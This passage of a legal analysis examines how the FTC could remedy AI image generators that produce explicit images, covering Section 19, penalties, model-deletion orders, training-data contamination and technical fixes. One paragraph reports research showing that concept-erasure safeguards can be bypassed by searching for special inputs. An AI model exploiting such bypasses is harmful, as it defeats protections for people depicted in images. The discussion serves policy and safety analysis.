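Section 19's "dishonest or fraudulent" test is easier to meet against a swindler than against a careless AI company. Releasing a generator that occasionally adds a nude person to an image of a car accident may be unfair, but it isn't obviously dishonest. The FTC would have a better chance if company records showed that executives knew how often children saw explicit images and hid the figures from parents. But on those facts, the agency could probably have charged the company with deception. Section 19 is therefore least useful against companies that made no promises, where the FTC most needs to rely on unfairness.

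A March 2026 ruling may narrow this route further. The FTC had found in its own hearings that Intuit deceptively advertised its TurboTax software as free. In *Intuit v. FTC*, the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held that the Constitution requires a court, rather than the agency, to decide such claims because they closely resemble common law fraud. Without a valid administrative order, the FTC can't take the second step under Section 19.

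Covington's *Fifth Circuit Holds That the FTC Cannot Use Administrative Adjudication* (2026) notes that the ruling covers only deceptive advertising and binds only courts in that circuit. But the FTC Act lets a company appeal an order in any circuit where it does business, so any large AI company could choose the Fifth Circuit, as Intuit did despite being based in California.

Cooley suggests that unfairness claims may survive because unfairness has no close equivalent in the common law, while BakerHostetler's *From AMG To Intuit* (2026) says courts could extend the ruling to them. An AI company could cite LabMD for the broader reading, because Tjoflat concluded there that the FTC's theory came from the common law of negligence. If the FTC defends a case about weak safeguards by comparing it to negligence, it may satisfy the Eleventh Circuit but lose in the Fifth. The FTC would be safer relying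 on statutes, such as those against nonconsensual intimate images.

### Penalties for breaking an order

A federal court can impose a civil penalty of up to $53,088 for each violation of a final FTC order (eCFR, *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts*, 2025). Each day of a continuing violation counts separately. The maximum usually rises with inflation every January, but it didn't in 2026 because a government shutdown prevented officials from collecting the necessary price data (Vought, *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, 2026).

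The size of a penalty would depend on how the FTC wrote the order. If an order banned unrequested explicit images outright, each image might count as a violation, and the penalty for 3,400 images could reach $180 million. A company facing that risk would block far more than it needed to. Under the measurable clause, the violation is offering a version that failed the test. If the company left that version online for 30 days, the maximum penalty would be about $1.6 million, which a large AI company could treat as a business expense. In that case, the FTC would have to ask the court for an injunction to take the version offline.

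## Orders to delete models

The FTC can rarely fine a company for a first violation, but it has gotten several companies to agree to destroy AI models, which can cost them far more than a fine. Lawyers call this remedy model deletion or algorithmic disgorgement. In nearly every case, the FTC alleged that the company had obtained or handled people's data unlawfully. The remedy is awkward to apply to explicit images, because a company can train an image generator on lawful data and still release a product that makes fake nude images of real people.

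### The first orders

*Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* (Lee, 2025) traces the remedy to a 2019 case against Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. The firm used a Facebook app to collect information on more than 50 million people, many of them friends of the app's users. Users had read that the app would not collect identifiable information, but it collected their Facebook IDs, which can identify a person. The FTC found this deceptive.

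The FTC's order in *In the Matter of Cambridge Analytica, LLC* required the firm to delete the data and "any information or work product, including any algorithms or equations," that came even partly from it. The firm had to do this within ten days of the order's effective date and then confirm the deletion in a sworn statement. The firm did not contest the case, and it had shut down in 2018, so there may have been little left to delete. The FTC noted in its opinion that Aleksandr Kogan, who had developed the app, and Alexander Nix, who had run the firm, also had to destroy algorithms derived from the data.

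The 2021 order against Everalbum became the template for later ones. Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever. In 2017 it added a feature that grouped pictures by the faces in them, and it used some of those pictures to develop its own facial recognition technology. According to the FTC, the company implied on its website that the feature was off unless a user turned it on. In fact, it was on by default, and until April 2019 most users couldn't turn it off.

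The FTC's order in *In the Matter of Everalbum, Inc.* gave the company 90 days to destroy "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using Biometric Information" from users of its Ever app. The company also had to delete the photographs of users who had asked to close their accounts, and the numerical descriptions it had made of users' faces without their consent. The clause on models was the broadest because it had no exception for users who had consented, so the company had to destroy a model even if only one Ever user's photograph was in the training data.

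In earlier cases the FTC let companies keep the technology they had built. Akin Gump's *FTC Requires Company to Delete Proprietary Algorithm* contrasts Everalbum with a settlement over children's data in which Google and YouTube did not have to give up any technology. Rohit Chopra, then a commissioner, called the new approach a "course correction". The public had to rely on Everalbum's sworn statement that it had deleted the models, although Biometric Update reported that the FTC agreed to publish the company's compliance report.

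### Children's data and home videos

In 2022 the FTC used the remedy against WW, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo, which ran a weight-tracking program for children as young as eight. The agency alleged that they had violated the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) by collecting children's information without properly notifying parents or getting their consent, and by keeping it too long. The companies also paid a penalty, according to Student Privacy Compass' *FTC Requires Algorithmic Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time*. The order copied the definition in the Everalbum order almost word for word, replacing biometric information with personal information collected from children through Kurbo. Edmodo, an online education platform, accepted a similar clause in 2023 after the FTC accused it of collecting children's data without parental consent.

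The 2023 order against Ring, Amazon's home camera company, was narrower. The FTC alleged that Ring had told customers its cameras were secure while giving hundreds of employees and contractors access to videos from bedrooms, bathrooms and nurseries. The FTC (2023) required Ring to destroy only models that it had identified, or could reasonably identify, as products of reviewing and labelling recordings from before March 2018. Under that wording, a company with poor records could argue that it couldn't tell which models were affected. Ring also paid $5.8 million for customer refunds, according to the FTC.

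That year, the agency proposed a different remedy for Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa. WilmerHale's *FTC Announces Enforcement Actions Against Amazon’s Alexa and Ring Divisions* (2023) describes a proposed order that would require Amazon to delete certain voice recordings and location data, as well as children's inactive accounts, and ban it from training algorithms with that data. Such a ban keeps unlawful data out of future models without requiring the company to destroy existing ones.

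These orders define the models by their origin and don't name them, so outsiders can't tell from the orders how many models the companies destroyed.

### The retreat in 2026

In 2024 the FTC put deletion clauses into three more settlements, with the antivirus company Avast, the telehealth company Cerebral and the location data broker X-Mode. All three cases concerned data the companies had allegedly collected unlawfully. Lee notes that two of the companies also had to tell third parties to delete data they had received, and that one of those instructions covered the third parties' models.

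The agency now seems less willing to order deletion. In March 2026 it settled with the dating site OkCupid, which had given users' photographs to the AI company Clarifai in 2014 in breach of its own privacy policy. Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, report that neither this settlement nor a $10 million settlement with Disney over children's privacy required anyone to delete anything. Commissioner Mark Meador said that people regard deletion of data and algorithms as "the more extreme measures". He also said that all options remained open but that a remedy "needs to actually solve the problem".

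Clarifai deleted the material anyway. Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) reports that the company certified to the FTC on April 7 that it had deleted the data, including 3 million photographs. Nine days later it told a member of Congress that it had also deleted any models trained on them. It didn't answer questions about how many models there had been or how long they had been in use. It had received the photographs 12 years earlier, which is long enough for a company to earn most of what a model is worth.

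### Why delete a model as well as the data

The reasoning behind the remedy comes from the law on ill-gotten money. Lee gives the example of an embezzler who takes $100,000 and buys property that rises in value to $150,000. The employer may be entitled to the whole property, since otherwise the embezzler would profit from the theft. Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, then a commissioner, applied the same principle to AI, writing that companies that collect data illegally "should not be able to profit from either the data or any algorithm" they developed with it (quoted in Mintz 2024).

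Deleting the training data alone wouldn't take away what a company gained from it, because a model keeps working after the data is gone. If Everalbum had deleted the photographs but kept its facial recognition models, it would have kept most of the photographs' value.

Courts that order defendants to give up ill-gotten money normally trace which gains came from the wrongdoing. The phrase "in whole or in part" lets the FTC skip most of that tracing, because it covers a model however little the unlawful data contributed. Skipping it is easier to defend for a model built largely from images of customers' faces than for one trained on billions of images that included a few thousand unlawful ones.

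### The untested legal basis

Slaughter based the remedy on the FTC's power to "order relief reasonably tailored to the violation of the law". No company has challenged that reading in court. Cambridge Analytica didn't oppose its order, and the others were settlements. In 2022 the FTC asked for public comment on putting the remedy into a regulation but never adopted one.

A company that fought a deletion order would probably cite *Jacob Siegel Co. v. FTC* (1946). The FTC had ordered a coat maker to stop using the name "Alpacuna", which falsely suggested that its coats contained vicuña wool. The Supreme Court gave the agency wide discretion over remedies but required them to be reasonably related to the violation. The Court sent the case back so that the FTC could consider whether adding a few clarifying words would protect buyers without destroying a valuable trade name. An AI company could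 similarly argue that the FTC should have considered filtering the model's outputs before ordering its deletion.

Companies could also challenge federal court orders to delete models. In *United States v. Edmodo, LLC* (N.D. Cal.), the government relied on COPPA and Section 13(b) of the FTC Act. Since *AMG*, Section 13(b) has supported injunctions but not repayment. A company could argue that destroying a finished model is more like repayment because it takes away the proceeds of past conduct.

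The FTC would reply that the company is still using the data whenever it runs the model. Tiffany Li, a law professor whom Lee cites, calls the trace that data leaves in a model an "algorithmic shadow". The FTC's reply is fairly persuasive if the model depends heavily on the unlawful data, but much less so if removing the data would hardly change the model.

### Abuse images and private photographs in training data

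Some image generators have unlawful material in their training data. LAION-5B, a dataset released by a German nonprofit in 2022, contained about 5.85 billion links to captioned images. Stable Diffusion's developers trained the image generator on parts of this dataset. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 3,226 entries that he suspected of linking to child sexual abuse material. Thiel compared digital fingerprints of the images with databases of known abuse images, and outside organizations confirmed about a thousand of them.

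LAION withdrew the dataset and published a cleaned version in August 2024, with 2,236 links removed. But cleaning a dataset doesn't change the models already trained on it. Thiel recommended that people stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 without safeguards. Runway, which had released that version, removed it from the model-sharing site Hugging Face in August 2024, though no public FTC order required it to.

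The FTC would have a fairly strong unfairness claim against a developer that trained on such material without checking for it. The children in the images couldn't have prevented this, and comparing images with the fingerprints of known abuse images is cheap. Whether the developer should have to destroy the model is a harder question. The wording of the Everalbum order would require deleting a model even if only about one in 1.8 million entries in its training data was suspect. Thiel thought the material probably influenced what the models generated, but recognized that a model can produce abuse images by combining what it has learned about children and about adult sexual content. Retraining without the 3,226 entries would not remove that ability.

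LAION-5B also included family photographs. In June 2024 Human Rights Watch reported finding 170 pictures of Brazilian children in a tiny sample of the dataset, some from personal blogs that few strangers would have visited. These pictures are a weaker basis for a deletion order. Everalbum had misled its own users, and WW had allegedly broken a specific law on collecting information from children. A developer that copies pictures from the open web has usually made no promises to the people in them, so the FTC would have to show that the copying itself was unfair.

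Model deletion would work best on a small scale. With free software and a few dozen photographs of a woman, someone can train a small add-on file that makes a general image model produce nudes of her. The person who trains the file misuses her photographs to cause the harm, and destroying the file deprives no one of anything lawful.

### When the training data is lawful

Most of the explicit images at issue have no such connection to unlawful training data. When a user asked Grok to undress a woman in a photograph, the user supplied the photograph. xAI may never have trained Grok on a picture of her, so an order to destroy models trained on her pictures might not affect Grok.

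The connection is weaker still for unrequested explicit output. Tuning a generator toward what people like can remove clothing from its pictures even if all the training data is lawful. In Friedrich and colleagues' experiment, cleaner data made no difference on harmless prompts. A company could therefore delete its generator, train a new one on cleaner data and still have the same problem.

Lee distinguishes "data-based" deletion, which targets a model because of how a company built it, from "use-based" deletion, which targets a model because of the harm it does. Use-based deletion is closer to a product recall. Lee found no successful order that was purely use-based, though some plaintiffs have asked for one. In *Garcia*, the mother who sued over her son's death wanted the chatbot's model destroyed partly because it was dangerous and partly because the company had allegedly trained on her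 son's conversations. The case settled before a court ruled on that request.

European law addresses the use of AI systems more explicitly. The EU's AI Act refers to the "recall" and "withdrawal" of systems that violate it, which some commentators read as a power to order deletion. The EU has also banned AI nudification apps, with fines of up to €35 million (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). The ban depends on what an app does, so a developer can't avoid it by showing that its training data was lawful.

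The FTC could get a similar result under Section 5 by seeking an injunction against offering the harmful product. Once the company takes a generator offline, users can no longer get explicit images from it. Deleting the model as well mainly prevents the company from bringing it back, which justifies the loss of the model only if the company can't fix it or is likely to ignore the injunction.

### Whether Rite Aid widened the remedy

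The Rite Aid settlement of 2023 is the closest precedent for ordering a company to delete a model because of its outputs. The FTC challenged Rite Aid's careless use of facial recognition but didn't allege that the company had collected the images unlawfully. Rite Aid still had to delete the photographs and videos from the system, and "any data, models, or algorithms derived in whole or part therefrom". It also had to instruct third parties that had received the images to do the same. EPIC defends the deletion requirement on the usual ground that a business shouldn't profit from such models.

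But the clause covered models built from Rite Aid's pictures, and those may not have been the models that produced the false matches. Lee points out that the clause would affect the underlying facial recognition model only if someone had trained it further on those pictures. A separate five-year ban on facial recognition kept Rite Aid's employees from accusing more innocent shoppers. Rite Aid had also stopped using the system in 2020, so it probably gave up little by agreeing to the deletion.

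A similar clause for Grok would cover the photographs that users submitted for undressing, the resulting images, and any later model that xAI trained on either. That could be worthwhile, because AI companies often use customers' material to improve their models. But xAI could keep the model that generated the images. To make xAI delete it, the FTC would need a new kind of clause, and xAI would have much more reason than Rite Aid did to fight in court.

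### Comparing technical remedies

Deletion is the most drastic of several ways to change what a generator produces.

| Remedy | What it removes | Cost | How to verify it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full deletion | The whole model, including its lawful uses | The model's value, plus the cost of any replacement | Sworn statements and inspection, though a hidden copy could survive |
| Retraining without the data | The data's direct influence | A new training run, and possibly lower quality | Training records, then tests of the new model |
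| Machine unlearning | Some of what the model learned, often incompletely | Usually a small part of a training run | Tests that include attempts to recover what was removed |
| Further safety training | A tendency to produce certain images | Usually much less than retraining | Repeated tests with known and secret prompts |
| Output filter | Explicit images, before the user sees them | Some computing and wrongful refusals | Tests and the company's logs |
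| Withdrawal of one feature | One way of producing the harm | The feature's lawful uses and revenue | Trying to use the feature on every app and website |

Retraining is expensive even when it works. Emad Mostaque, then the chief executive of Stability AI, said that training the original Stable Diffusion cost about $600,000, and today's leading models cost far more to train. Retraining can also make the product worse. In 2022, Stability AI removed most explicit images from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0. Users complained that the new version was bad at drawing people, and many kept using the older one. The company loosened the restriction within weeks.

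Machine unlearning is an attempt to make a model behave as if it had never been trained on certain data. One reliable method is to divide the data into parts and train a separate model on each, so that the company has to retrain only the model that used the unlawful data. The company must set this up before training, and the method is poorly suited to a generator that learns from all its data together.

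Other methods adjust a finished model to suppress a concept such as nudity. In *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods for Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023), Pham and colleagues showed that none of the methods they tested had fully removed the target concept. The researchers could bring the concept back by searching for a special input, without changing the model. This weakness is serious if users are trying to make nudes, but it matters less for unrequested explicit output, because someone who types "car accident" isn't searching for a way around the safeguard.

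Unlearning also can't guarantee that a model will never produce a certain kind of image. Cooper and colleagues argue in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) that removing information from a model is different from preventing an output, because the model may generate similar content from the information that remains. A company could remove every unlawful picture, such as the abuse images in LAION-5B, and still have a model that combines elements of lawful pictures into harmful ones.

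Further safety training is a more direct way than deletion to address a generator that adds nudity unprompted. If a reward model has pushed the generator toward bare skin, the company can retrain the generator with a penalty for that tendency. The generator may still be able to draw nudes, which is useful to adults who want them, but a determined user could exploit that ability. An output filter can catch some of the remaining failures, though it will also block some harmless images.

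Withdrawing a feature is the easiest remedy to check. If an order required xAI to switch off sexualized edits of real people's photographs, an investigator could request one using a consenting adult's photograph and see whether Grok still produced it. The order would have to cover Grok's separate website and app as well as its account on X.

### Deployers, derived models and open weights

A deletion order can hurt businesses that did nothing wrong. Lee notes that many unrelated products may rely on one model that its developer runs in the cloud. If OpenAI had to destroy an image model, every company that used it through OpenAI's developer interface would lose it at once, including companies whose own filters had worked. A transition period would give them time to find a replacement, but it would also prolong the harm unless the order restricted the dangerous uses in the meantime.

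Deletion orders are also complicated by derived models. Developers often adapt an existing model to a new purpose or train a new model on an old one's outputs. A model adapted from an unlawful one almost certainly counts as "developed in whole or in part" from the original data. The phrase less clearly covers a new model trained only on the old one's outputs. A broad reading could require deleting several generations of products, while a narrow one would let a company copy the old model's abilities into a new model before deleting the old one.

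A deletion order may not bind third parties who already have a copy of the model. The orders against Cambridge Analytica and Everalbum apply to the company, its staff, and others who act with it and have notice of the order. A stranger who downloaded an open-weight model years earlier is not in any of these groups. Lee thinks it is unclear what would happen if third parties refused an instruction to delete like the one Rite Aid had to send, because they never agreed to the settlement.

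For open-weight models, a deletion order works mostly as a ban on further distribution. After Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5, the model was harder to find on an official page, but people who had already downloaded it could keep using and sharing it. Users can also switch off any filter, so the only dependable time to fix an open-weight model is before its release.

### Narrower remedies

Hutson and Winters (2022), in *America's Next "Stop Model!"*, argue for using deletion more often. They argue that a company that could lose its main product over badly sourced data will keep better track of where its data comes from. They accept that the remedy is blunt, and that an inaccurate privacy policy could contaminate a model and, in some cases, effectively shut a company down. They think this severity is needed to deter careless data collection, and they want legislatures to write the remedy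 into law so that companies can't challenge the FTC's authority to use it.

The deterrence argument is strongest for data that a company chose to collect, because a developer can decide not to train on its customers' private photographs. But it can't be certain that a generator will never add a nude to an innocent picture, so the threat of deletion might lead it to block many harmless outputs.

Wilf-Townsend (2024), in *Ordering Model Deletion*, argues that deleting a model would often be disproportionate and contrary to law, using the New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI as an example. He wants courts and enforcers to answer a set of questions before they order it. Lee objects that deletion can burden innocent parties but have little effect on the wrongdoer. She would ask whether a remedy addresses the particular harm and how it would affect everyone who depends on the model, and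 she wants enforcers to have more remedies available.

Those criteria favor a graduated order for most image generators. The FTC could require xAI to turn off Grok's editing of real people's photographs and restore it only after an outside tester confirmed that a block on sexualized edits worked. If the block kept failing, photo editing would stay off, but the rest of Grok would remain available. For unrequested explicit output, a release test like the one in the measurable clause would usually be enough. The FTC would have a better argument for deletion against an app built only to undress people in photographs, or a company that kept putting a failed model back online.
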